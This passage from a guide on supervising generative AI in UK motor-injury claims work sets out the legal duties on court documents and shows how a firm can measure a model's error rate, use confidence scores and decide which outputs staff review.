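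Generative AI is in some ways more like a template than an assistant. In another of the SRA's fictional cases, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm advised clients from a standard template. The property developer changed its lease terms, but nobody updated the template or realised that the paralegals had to read the leases as well. The supervising partner looked at current work only when a paralegal asked for help. The errors continued for more than five years, and the disciplinary tribunal fined the firm £15,000. A model's repeated errors can be harder to spot than a template's, because the model may vary the wording enough to make each letter look individually written.

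Volume also limits the comparison with staff. A solicitor who read the invented firm's outputs for seven hours a day, at ten minutes each, would get through about 880 of the 6,000 in a month of 21 working days. Under the SRA's approach, the firm could let the rest through unread only if the work were low-risk and a sample gave real assurance about its quality. The *Mazur* principle of responsibility therefore applies readily to a model, but the court's allowance for lighter checking of routine work does not automatically extend to one. A solicitor who samples an experienced paralegal's files needs separate evidence before checking a model's drafts as lightly.

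### Court documents in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. Its working group on AI is chaired by Sir Colin Birss, who also wrote the leading judgment in *Mazur*. On 17 February 2026 the group published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, on whether lawyers need new court rules. The proposals differ by type of document and exclude "administrative uses" such as spell-checking and transcription.

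| Document | Proposal in February 2026 | Position after consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of case, such as a defence | Names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility; no further rule | Existing duties are sufficient |
| Skeleton argument (a written outline of the legal case) | The same | Existing duties are sufficient |
| Witness statement for a hearing before trial | The same | Still under consideration |
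| Trial witness statement prepared by a lawyer | Lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content | Still under consideration |
| Expert report | Expert explains any AI use and identifies the tools | Support for "proportionate transparency" |

For pleadings and arguments, the proposal follows the same logic as *Mazur*. The court needs to know who is responsible, and that person has to make sure the document is right. One regulated firm, Garfield Law, already uses an AI platform to produce documents including particulars of claim, which set out a claimant's case. Lawyers oversee the documents.

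Trial witness statements should, where practicable, be in the witness's own words. The proposed declaration would rule out using AI to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence. Suppose a driver tells her solicitor, "I think the light was amber", and a model tidies this into "The light was amber". The edit removes a doubt that might have decided who was to blame, and no one could find the change by reading the finished statement.

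The proposal would extend an idea from the specialist Business and Property Courts, where a lawyer already has to certify trial statements, to ordinary civil trials, including those over motor accidents. It would also depart from the principle that the duty attaches to the work. Solicitors have long drafted statements from interviews, and they too can turn a witness's "I think" into a fact. The declaration would restrict the use of AI without helping the court detect the same change by a solicitor. A record of the interview would help detect both, because someone could compare it with the statement. The interim report recognises that AI-drafted statements could mislead if nobody has to keep such records.

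The consultation closed in April. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that respondents disagreed about extra safeguards for witness statements. The working group is considering whether statements of truth, disclosure duties and cross-examination already deal with the risk. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* welcomes the decision not to add rules for ordinary drafting and expects the final report later in 2026. The law firm responded to the consultation and writes for insurers, so its approval is unsurprising, but it warns them that witness evidence often decides motor claims. The Civil Justice Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, lists only the interim report, and none of the proposed declarations is a rule yet.

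### The American rules

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of professional conduct, which become binding only when a state adopts them. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* explains that the ABA applied these rules to generative AI on 29 July 2024, covering duties that include competence, candour towards courts and supervision. Under the opinion, which is advisory, how much a lawyer must independently verify depends on the tool and the task.

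The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses a model to summarise a large set of contracts. If she has checked the model's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts themselves and found them accurate, she does not necessarily need to read all the rest. Using a model to generate ideas may also need less checking. But lawyers may not let a model advise a client or negotiate a client's claim on its own, because these tasks need a lawyer's judgement. A lawyer for an injured driver could therefore have a model draft a counter-offer, but could not let it negotiate with the insurer unsupervised.

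This standard gives firms a reason to test their tools, which a rule requiring them to read everything would not. But it works only if the test resembles the later work, because a model that summarises short commercial leases accurately may still miss a second injury in a long medical report.

In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an attorney to sign each pleading, motion and similar paper filed for a represented client. By presenting the paper to the court, the attorney certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis in existing law or a non-frivolous argument for changing it. Factual claims must have evidence behind them or be identified as likely to gain it after further investigation. The court can impose sanctions for a breach. The rule does not mention AI, but it applies to filings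 drafted with it. An attorney who has never opened a cited case will struggle to show that she made a reasonable inquiry into whether it supports her argument.

Rule 11 does not govern most motor injury claims, because they go to state courts, which have their own rules. It also does not cover requests and responses in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A separate federal rule requires a signature on those.

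Some judges have added requirements for AI. The Civil Justice Council quotes a May 2025 order by Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a filing in his cases must disclose this, identify the generated parts, name the tool and explain how it was used. They must also certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record. A federal district in northern Texas requires lawyers to disclose AI use on the first page of a brief, and the judge can ask which parts AI produced. Unlike Arteaga's order, the Texas rule as quoted does not require the lawyer to confirm that anyone checked the output.

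### Whether lawyers should have to disclose AI use

Supporters of compulsory disclosure can argue that it helps a judge or opponent see where to look for errors. It may also remind a hurried lawyer to check, especially if the form includes a certificate like Arteaga's. For expert evidence, they can also argue that disclosure is fairer, because one expert may have relied on a model while the other did the analysis by hand.

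The Civil Justice Council gives several reasons for caution about requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers may soon find it hard to say when they used it. Rule-makers would have to decide whether to cover research tools as well as drafting tools, and each disclosure could lead to further questions and delay. Naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the software. A lawyer who has not checked her citations may also complete the disclosure carelessly.

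For legal argument, the case against general disclosure of AI use seems stronger. The opponent and the judge can look up a cited case without knowing how the lawyer found it, and a fabricated case is equally serious whether or not AI produced it. A certificate that the lawyer has checked every citation is more useful, because it concerns the accuracy of the work. New South Wales takes roughly this approach to written submissions. An author who used AI must confirm in the document that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant.

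Disclosing AI use is more useful for evidence, because nobody can look up what a witness remembers, and an expert's report may not reveal that a model supplied part of the analysis. Judges can ask about AI use even without a general rule requiring disclosure. Guidance issued to judges in England and Wales in October 2025 says lawyers who use AI responsibly need not normally mention it, but a judge may sometimes need to ask them to confirm they have verified their research.

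### What a person always checks, and what the firm can decide

Before a document goes to court, a lawyer should open every authority it cites and confirm that the source supports the argument. Someone also has to check the factual claims against the evidence, and any witness statement against what the witness said. Whoever signs a statement of truth must read the document and honestly believe its contents. These checks apply however accurate the model has been, so the firm cannot replace them by checking a sample or relying on a confidence score.

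These checks need not take much of the total review time. Suppose that 100 of the invented firm's 2,000 monthly claims reach court, and that the insurers' solicitors file a defence and a witness statement in each. At 45 minutes per document, checking all 200 would take 150 hours a month, compared with 1,000 hours for the firm's routine outputs.

The firm has more freedom over internal chronologies, first drafts and routine letters. It can read some of these documents and check only a sample of others, as long as the risk to clients justifies that choice. SRA rules require solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, and the SRA expects them to record why they chose their system of supervision. Other law may still remove that freedom. For example, an injury offer might be routine under the SRA's approach, but UK data protection law effectively requires a person to take part in making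 it.

Summaries are harder to classify, because an internal note can become the basis for a signed document. In a fictional example in the SRA's guidance, a solicitor at a firm that handles low-value road accident claims lets unqualified staff summarise medical experts' reports, but decides herself whether each report is adequate and whether it helps or harms the claim. She could not safely decide this from a summary alone, because the summary might omit the passage that makes the report inadequate. If a model writes the summary, the firm can skip a separate check of it only if the solicitor reads the report.

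## Measuring how often the output is wrong

A firm that wants to skip or lighten review of some of its model's work needs to know how often that work is wrong. It can find out by running the model on closed files and comparing the output with answers people worked out independently. The invented firm would test valuations, letters and data extracts separately, because a model can be good at one task and poor at another. The figures below are for valuations.

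### Setting up the test

The firm first writes down what counts as a material error, meaning one that, if left uncorrected, would change a decision, an amount or a legal position, or harm someone's privacy. It also grades errors by severity, because a wrong figure calls for a different response than a stranger's medical record appearing in the output.

| Severity | Examples in a motor injury claim |
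|---|---|
| Critical | An invented injury; an unintended admission of liability; another claimant's medical details |
| Serious | A missed second injury; a wrong recovery period that changes the tariff figure |
| Minor, so not material | A clumsy sentence; a misspelt street name in an internal note |

This list has to exist before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, staff keen to launch may find reasons to call an awkward error minor.

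Next, the firm lists every claim of each type that closed in the past year and draws files at random. The list should include claims that went to court, abandoned claims and files with poor scans, which a manager choosing "typical" files would probably leave out. Portal claims take about a year to settle, so some closed files will fall under an older whiplash tariff, and the right answer for each file has to use the tariff that applied to that accident.

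Three hundred files carry less information if many come from the same source. Medical reports from one agency may share a layout, for example, and a model that misreads the layout could get them all wrong. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of files from each source and *ρ* measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different sources) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of files by the design effect gives the number of unrelated files that would be equally informative.

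Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured *ρ* at about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project and 0.74 for maths problems from the same template. If the firm took 30 files from each of ten agencies, its 300 files would be as informative as about 145 unrelated files at the lower value, but only 13 at the higher. The value of *ρ* for medical reports could be anywhere in that range, so the firm should spread its sample over as many agencies, solicitors and insurers as it can.

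Two experienced people value each claim independently. They see the evidence, but not the model's output, the original settlement or each other's figure. Independence matters because experts disagree more than their managers expect. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an audit at one insurer, where claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims differed by a median of 43%. In a separate survey, senior executives typically expected experts to differ by about 10%.

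The test therefore needs a range of acceptable answers for injuries outside the tariff. The firm might accept any figure from 10% below the lower of the two assessors' valuations to 10% above the higher, and send the file to a third person if the valuations differ by more than 20%. If its staff varied as much as that insurer's adjusters, more than half the files would go to the third person. The firm would then need clearer valuation guidance before it could sensibly test a model. At 20 minutes a file each, the two assessors would need 200 hours in total for 300 files.

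The firm then runs the model exactly as it will in daily use, with the same version, settings, instructions and scanned documents. If the software will retrieve similar past claims for the model to consult, the test must include that step. The firm must also remove the settlement and later letters from each test file, and keep the test claims out of the store of past claims, so that the model can't copy the answer.

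A person compares each output with the agreed answer and records the most serious error, if any, and where it began. For example, a wrong recovery period in the valuation may have come from the data extract. The results should show the overall error rate and the number of errors and files for each claim type and each group of claimants.

### What 300 files can show

Suppose the assessors find six material errors in 300 valuations drawn at random from unrelated sources. At that rate of 2%, 40 of the firm's 2,000 valuations a month would be wrong. But another 300 files might have produced three errors, or ten. A 95% confidence interval allows for this variation. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

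For six errors in a test of 300, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%, or 15 to 86 wrong valuations a month. There would be only a 2.5% chance of six or more errors if the true error rate were at the lower limit, and the same chance of six or fewer if it were at the upper limit.

The usual textbook formula gives 0.4% to 3.6%, which is too optimistic at the upper end. Miller (2024) recommended that formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* as part of a more statistical approach to testing language models. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that it is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. They generally prefer the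 Wilson interval, which gives 0.9% to 4.3% here, because they consider the exact interval too wide. A slightly cautious interval seems acceptable for deciding how much to rely on a model.

A sample with no errors also leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance that all 300 valuations are right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A model that gets 1% of valuations wrong would therefore still produce an error-free sample about 5% of the time. So the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, or 20 wrong valuations a month.

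Dividing three by the number of files gives almost the same limit without the calculation. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects they looked for in a trial but did not find. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For 99% confidence, the three becomes about 4.6, which raises the limit for 300 files to 1.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples of more than 30 and warns researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the side effect. The same caution applies to a test of valuations, because assessors who overlook injuries the model missed can report no errors for a poor model.

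A similar calculation shows how many files the firm must check to have a good chance of finding a rare error. If the true error rate is 0.5%, checking 100 files gives a 39% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 300 gives a 78% chance. It takes about 600 to reach 95%. One error may reveal a fault that the firm can fix, but it gives only a rough idea of the error rate.

The overall error rate can also hide a weakness in one type of claim. If the sample matched the portal's mix, about 80 of the 300 claims would fall under the tariff alone, and only 12 would be neither tariff-only nor mixed. One error among the 80 would be consistent with a true error rate as high as 6.8%, and no errors among the 12 would be consistent with a rate as high as about 22%.

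The firm can draw extra files from the rarer types, but it must then weight the results by each type's share of its work. Suppose it takes 100 files of each type and finds no errors in the tariff-only claims, one in the mixed claims and five in the rest. The raw error rate is still 2%. Weighted by the portal's mix, it is about 0.9%, because the type with the most errors makes up only 4% of claims. The firm should consider both the weighted rate and the 5% rate for the rare type when it decides what to review.

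Differences in error rates between groups of claimants are harder to measure. A model might make more errors with statements from people who write in a second language. If the sample included 60 such claimants and their files had no errors, the true error rate for that group could still be nearly 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% in one group and 4% in another, the firm would need about 1,100 files from each. It would have to combine results over many months to get that many, so it should record each claimant's group from the start.

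### Why past decisions are a poor answer key

Comparing the model's output with what handlers decided at the time would be much cheaper than using assessors. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured a claims model this way. It used about two million car warranty claims from PCMI, a company that supplies software to insurers and claims companies and employs one of the researchers. In each claim, technicians had described the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair. The researchers trained a fairly small open model to propose the repair from the complaint and cause.

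People compared the model's proposals with the recorded repairs in 200 claims and scored each match from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score of 0.8 or more as accurate. The model reached that level in 81.5% of the claims, and in 92.0% of those with clear, consistent records. The same model, given written instructions instead of the extra training, reached that level in 64.4% of its usable answers.

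These results are good evidence that training on past claims helps a model reproduce past claims. They do not show that the repairs were right, because the graders compared each answer with the record and nobody inspected the car again. The researchers acknowledge that some records contain administrative comments or incomplete diagnoses instead of the true repair. Graders could therefore mark down a correct answer or give credit for one that repeats a technician's mistake.

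Past decisions can still contain expertise. Among 2,953 claims that mentioned damage to a tyre's sidewall, technicians had repaired the tyre in only four. The trained model proposed one repair, while the version given only instructions proposed 262. Under US road safety guidance, sidewall punctures are generally beyond repair, which is an independent reason to trust the record in this case.

Past insurance payouts may be consistently too low. The FCA estimates that 270,000 UK motorists will receive £200 million because insurers underpaid past claims for stolen or written-off cars. In some cases, insurers had automatically deducted money for damage they assumed was already there. The FCA's *Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles* (2024) also criticised low first offers that insurers expected to raise if the customer objected. A model that copied those offers would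 closely match past decisions but underpay customers who did not object.

The FCA's findings are about vehicles, but injury settlements have a similar weakness. They show what both sides accepted, which may be too little if the claimant needed money quickly.

Past errors can influence a model even if nobody trained it on them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) examines systems that show a model similar past decisions alongside the policy. Without past cases, one model approved a borderline request on some attempts and refused it on others. When the researchers showed it past cases labelled as approvals, it approved the request all six times, although the facts and criteria had not changed. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the firm should check the outcomes of past claims before its software gives them to a model as examples.

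The firm can still compare the model's output with past decisions as a cheap first step, because where they disagree, either the model or the handler may have made a mistake. It must also check a random sample of cases where the model and handler agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

Using a second model to score outputs would save time too, but the warranty study suggests its scores can be unreliable. Mo and colleagues report that a model scored 81 of 1,500 answers (5.4%) below 0.8, while human graders scored 18.5% of their 200 answers below that level. The samples differed, but the large gap suggests that the model was too lenient. It was also too strict at times, because 35 of its 81 low scores involved only a difference in wording or level of detail. A firm could use a model to sort outputs for scoring, but people should score the sample used to calculate the error rate.

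### Supplier figures and public benchmarks

A supplier's accuracy figure may be true but misleading. In the warranty study, the model with written instructions was 64.4% accurate, but only on the 59 of 200 answers that people could use. If the other 141 are counted as failures, it was right in 38 of 200 cases, or 19%. The trained model's accuracy also rose by more than ten percentage points when the researchers left out the messier records. A firm should ask what the supplier counted as an error, which files it left out and which version it tested. Even if the answers are good, the figure would still be based on other people's files, and a claims company has to handle its own messy files too.

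Public benchmarks are standard tests for comparing models. On *InsClaimBench* (2026), a benchmark for insurance claims, six models made the right payout decision in 74–80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48–73%. A firm can use results like these to choose models to try, but not to determine its own error rate, which also depends on its instructions, scans and mix of injuries.

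A model's strong general reputation also can't replace measuring its errors on the task itself. When Mo and colleagues compared five commercial models on the warranty claims, 66% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were close enough to the recorded repair, against 47% for the more advanced GPT-5.2. The comparison measured text similarity, so it may have penalised correct answers that were worded differently. But the result suggests that a newer model can suit a firm's task less well than an older one.

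### Checking after launch

After launch, the firm keeps the 5% control sample from the earlier table, or 100 valuations a month. The sample should include valuations that a handler later changed. An assessor values each claim without seeing the model's figure or the handler's. Comparing the assessor's figure with the model's original figure gives the model's error rate, and comparing it with the final offer gives the error rate after review. Handlers' corrections cannot replace this sample because they include only the errors that handlers noticed.

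The FCA's review of vehicle valuations criticised an insurer that audited only a small sample of cases once a year, even though it outsourced parts of most total-loss claims. Another insurer monitored only complaints data. Complaints are especially weak evidence about a model, because a claimant who receives a plausible but low offer may never realise it is wrong.

The firm should decide in advance which results will change the process. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away a bad month and treat a good one as proof that the process works. The table gives possible rules for the invented firm, assuming its pre-launch test found a 2% error rate.

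| Result in the control sample | Response |
|---|---|
| One critical error | Hold that kind of output until the firm has found and fixed the cause |
| Seven or more material errors in a month's 100 checks | Stop using the model for valuations; handlers work without it |
| Eleven or more in a quarter's 300 checks | Tighten the process, for example with a second handler's check |
| None in 600 checks | Loosen the process where the law allows |
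| Any other result | No change |

If the true rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would trigger the monthly rule in about 0.4% of months and the quarterly rule in about 4% of quarters. If the rate doubled to 4%, the quarterly rule would have about a two-in-three chance of triggering in any given quarter. The monthly rule is for sudden failures, and would have an 88% chance of triggering in the first month if the rate jumped to 10%.

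By the rule of three, finding no errors in 600 checks puts the error rate below about 0.5%. But a model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail that test about 45% of the time. The firm could instead allow up to one error in 950 checks. That model would then pass about 75% of the time, and the test would give nearly the same assurance, but it would take more than nine months. Whether 0.5% is the right target depends on what errors and reviews cost.

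In England, loosening review could mean dropping the second handler's check of injury valuations. The first handler would still need to take part in each offer, because data protection law effectively requires it. Routine letters would need their own control sample.

Whenever the supplier changes the model or the firm changes its instructions, the firm should repeat the full test before the new version handles live claims. Its contract with the supplier should therefore guarantee notice of updates or let the firm stay on a fixed version. New tariffs or a new layout for medical reports are also good reasons to retest. In its vehicle review, the FCA said insurers that change their valuation method should check that customers do not receive systematically poorer outcomes.

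Running both versions on the same files makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version makes six errors in 300 files and the new one makes nine. If both get the same four files wrong, the new version has corrected two old errors and introduced five new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur about 45% of the time. This is therefore weak evidence that the new version is worse, but someone should still read the five new errors, because one might be an invented injury.

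The retest also needs some new files, because staff may have adjusted the instructions until the old errors disappeared, which improves the score on those files without necessarily helping with others. Once the new version goes live, the count towards the 600 clean checks restarts at zero, because the earlier checks were of a different system.

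## Deciding which outputs a person reviews

Whether the firm should check every valuation depends on the error rate (2% here), the cost of an error, how often reviewers catch errors, and the cost of a review. A simple rule combining these figures works well for frequent, modest errors but badly for rare large losses and unfamiliar cases, so the firm also needs fixed triggers that send an output to a person whatever the result of the calculation.

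### The cost rule

Review is worth its cost when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c* + *h*, where:

- *p* is the chance that the output contains a material error
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of material errors that a reviewer finds and corrects
- *L* is the average loss from an uncorrected error, to everyone affected
- *c* is the cost of the review
- *h* is the expected harm from reviewers spoiling output that was correct.

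Suppose a ten-minute review of a valuation costs the invented firm £15, reviewers catch 60% of material errors, and an uncorrected error costs £3,000 on average. If 2% of valuations are wrong and reviewers never spoil a correct one, each review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × £3,000, or £36. That is more than twice the £15 cost, so the firm should review valuations. The break-even error rate is £15 ÷ (0.6 × £3,000), or 0.83%.

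Reviewing every routine acknowledgement letter, by contrast, costs more than it saves. With the same error and catch rates but a loss of only £40 per error, each £3 review prevents 48p of loss. The firm should send these letters unread and check a sample. A commentary on Mondaq about the SRA's warning notice similarly advises lighter controls for internal meeting notes than for court submissions.

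In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worth its cost if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the chance that the output is correct and *r* is the chance that it is still wrong after review. For the firm's valuations, *q* is 98%. Reviewers miss 40% of the errors in the other 2%, so *r* is 0.8%, and *c*/*L* is 0.5%. The right-hand side is therefore 98.7%, which is more than *q*, so the firm should review the valuations. Lonkar gives a proof but no data, and the rule is reliable only if the firm's figures are accurate.

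*L* is probably the least certain of those figures. Misreading the recovery period by a month could change an offer by £550. If that were the typical loss, a review would prevent an average loss of only £6.60 and would not be worth doing. Reviewing valuations is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than £1,250. The £3,000 figure assumes that many errors are larger, such as a missed second injury, and that they also cause complaints, rework and delay.

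The error rate is uncertain too. Each review would prevent about £13 of loss at the lower limit of the test's confidence interval, 0.7%, and about £77 at the upper limit, 4.3%. Reviewing is still the better choice, because the firm would lose about £2 a valuation at the lower rate but gain about £62 at the higher one. It could stop reviewing once the error rate is below the break-even rate of 0.83%, so the earlier target of 0.5% is stricter than necessary on these costs. About 360 checks without an error would put the rate below 0.83% with 95% confidence.

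Setting *h* at zero makes reviewers look better than they are, because it ignores the correct valuations they wrongly change. If they wrongly changed 0.5% of the correct valuations, and each mistake cost £3,000, *h* would be £14.70 and the total cost of a review would nearly double. If they wrongly changed more than about 0.7%, review would do more harm than good. A firm that counts every change as a corrected error would never notice this harm. Lonkar recommends recording needless changes to correct output separately from the errors that reviewers correct and the errors they accept.

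Where the law already requires a person to be involved, the firm can use the rule only to decide whether to add further checks. In England a handler effectively has to take part in every injury offer, so the firm would be deciding whether to add a second handler's review. In that case, *p* is the share of valuations that are still wrong after the first handler has finished.

### How confidence scores work

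The firm can improve on using a single error rate for every valuation by routing outputs by confidence. A person then reviews only the outputs that score below a threshold, where most of the errors should be.

Scores are calibrated if they match how often outputs are correct, so that about nine in ten outputs scored 90% are correct. To measure calibration error, testers sort outputs into bands by score, compare each band's average score with its share of correct outputs, and average the gaps.

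Ranking is a separate property that concerns only whether correct outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested several open models and found high calibration error alongside strong ranking.

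*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 87 open mathematics problems and compared its estimated chances of success with the results. The estimates were far too high, but their AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a solved problem usually had a higher estimate than an unsolved one.

A firm can use scores like these even if their values are inaccurate. It can group its test files into bands by score, measure the error rate in each band, and set the threshold where the rate falls below the break-even point. But six errors in 300 files are far too few to divide into bands, so the hypothetical firm would have to combine several months of control samples first. The method also doesn't work if the scores are poor at ranking files by their likelihood of error.

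### Where the scores come from

The easiest score to get is the model's own stated confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026), who works for an AI company, asked six models 41 questions about an invented finance and insurance file room, three times each. When the room held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90 or more, with an average of about 98, but only 83% were right. Scores that vary so little can hardly help a firm decide which answers a person should review. The scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 were more useful, because it was right on 95% of the answers it scored at 90 or more but on only 65% of the 20 it scored in the 80s. An audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so the models were probably less overconfident than these figures suggest.

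Some recent models were better calibrated in other tests. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, whereas some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found calibration errors ranging from about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on portraits but overconfident on financial files, which is a good reason for a firm to test any confidence score on its own claims. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also found that confidence was a better guide to errors on tasks the model already did well, but a firm needs the scores most on tasks the model does badly.

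Another method is to run the model several times and check whether the answers agree. This finds random errors, but a model that misreads a table may misread it the same way every time. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran three small models on questions about company accounts, then took eight more answers to each question. When all eight agreed with the original answer, that answer was still wrong in 15–23% of cases, depending on the model.

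Wang also had one of these models judge whether its own answers were true. Reviewing the 20% of answers with the worst scores would have covered 37% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random selection. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activity during generation raised this to 45%, but a firm can use that method only on models it runs itself.

A second model can check the first. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with questions built from US court opinions that asked what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct answer, so the model should have replied that none of the options fitted. On the questions used to test combinations of models, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong citation 18.4% of the time. Accepting its answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed cut this to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions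 that went to a person although the correct answer was available from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Demir argues that the lawyer or firm, not the supplier, should choose between these two kinds of error. When a wrong citation was treated as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the questions to a person. For the invented firm's valuations, the ratio is 200 to one.

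Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sánchez compared models from six companies and found that they tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a revised version. Buying the second model from a different supplier may help, but the firm shouldn't treat that model as an independent check.

Software can also choose outputs for review by checking the file itself for a poor scan, a missing page, a second injury, or a recovery period that differs between the data extract and the valuation. These checks don't rely on the model's own assessment, and a handler can see why a file was flagged. Evidence from medicine suggests that looking beyond the model's confidence can help. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a model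 to work out patients' successive treatments. To bring the remaining errors down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients when they were chosen at random, 62% when chosen by the model's confidence, and 45% when chosen by the new method.

A firm can combine several of these signals. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small statistical model that uses word probabilities, stated confidence and two warning flags to predict when a content moderation system is wrong. One flag means that the evidence is inadequate, and the other that the policy does not cover the case. The distinction would help in claims work, because a firm would deal with an illegible medical report by getting a better copy, and with a gap in the valuation guidance by changing the guidance. The researchers, most of whom work for the moderation company Zefr, report lower costs than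 with existing methods.

A firm should set the score threshold for review in its own software and not let the model decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models information about how accurate their predictions were likely to be, then asked whether to act or refer the case to a person. GPT-5-mini usually acted once the likely accuracy passed 53%, while two other models leaned towards referral however accurate they were. The invented firm's break-even accuracy is about 99.2%, and a model is unlikely to adopt that threshold by itself. Telling one small model that errors cost four times as much as referrals raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%, although letting it reason at length as well raised the figure to 79%. Most of the models tested were small or are now old.

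### Routing 2,000 valuations

Suppose a score puts 400 of the invented firm's monthly valuations below the threshold and 1,600 above it. The 40 expected errors divide as follows.

| | Low-confidence valuations | High-confidence valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 400 | 1,600 |
| Material errors | 32 | 8 |
| Error rate | 8% | 0.5% |
| Cost of reviewing them all | £6,000 | £24,000 |
| Errors caught | About 19 | About 5 |
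| Cost per error caught | About £310 | £5,000 |

Reviewing the 400 low-confidence valuations is clearly worthwhile. Reviewing the other 1,600 would cost £5,000 for every error caught, and an error causes only £3,000 of loss. After paying for the reviews, the firm and everyone else affected are better off by about £51,600 a month if it reviews only the 400, and by £42,000 if it reviews all 2,000. However, about 21 wrong valuations go out each month if it reviews only the 400, compared with 16 if it reviews them all.

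This example assumes an excellent score. The firm is right to skip the 1,600 only if the lowest-scoring fifth contains at least two-thirds of the errors. If it contained 37%, the share Wang found for self-assessment, about 1.6% of the other valuations would still be wrong. Reviewing each of those valuations costs £15 and would prevent £28 of loss, so the firm should review everything. The comparison is a little unfair to Wang's method, because the model in that test got 30% of its answers wrong, and even a perfect score could have put only two-thirds of those errors in the lowest fifth. But a supplier's promise to cut review by 80% is worth checking this way before accepting it.

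The eight errors above the threshold never reach a reviewer, so only the control sample can reveal them. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which uses one model to screen the work of others, gives the share of outputs that are wrong but pass the screen as π(1 − *r*), where π is the share of outputs that need correcting and *r* is the share of those the screen detects. Here that is 2% × (1 − 80%), or 0.4% of the 2,000 valuations. A 5% sample takes 80 high-confidence valuations a month and would include about two errors every five months, so the firm will be slow to notice if the score starts to fail.

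When reviewers don't have time to check every output that qualifies, the one most likely to be wrong isn't always the best one to check first. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) created 720 answers, half of them wrong, and set a limit of 144 reviews. Ranking the answers by risk alone selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the source documents. Ranking them by risk, ease of correction and seriousness together selected about 102. The researchers work for a company, and they wrote the errors and assigned the values for ease of correction themselves, so the study demonstrates the method but doesn't measure how real reviewers perform.

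In the cost rule, *d* varies between errors. A reviewer can easily correct a wrong recovery period from the medical report, but may not recognise a poor judgement about how far two injuries overlap. However, sorting by ease of correction can leave a whole kind of error unreviewed. In that test, the combined ranking sent reviewers none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. If the firm knows that reviewers rarely catch a serious kind of error, it should have a handler make that judgement without the model instead of leaving the output at the bottom of the queue.

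### Fixed triggers

An average loss hides the rare claim in which an error would be ruinous. Even if the model were wrong on only one valuation in 1,000, a £15 review would pay for itself on any claim where an error could cost more than £25,000. By Lonkar's calculation, proving that the error rate was that low would take about 3,000 checks without a single error. It is much simpler to set a value above which a person reviews every claim. A small firm may want a lower limit, because it might not survive a loss that a larger firm could spread over thousands of claims.

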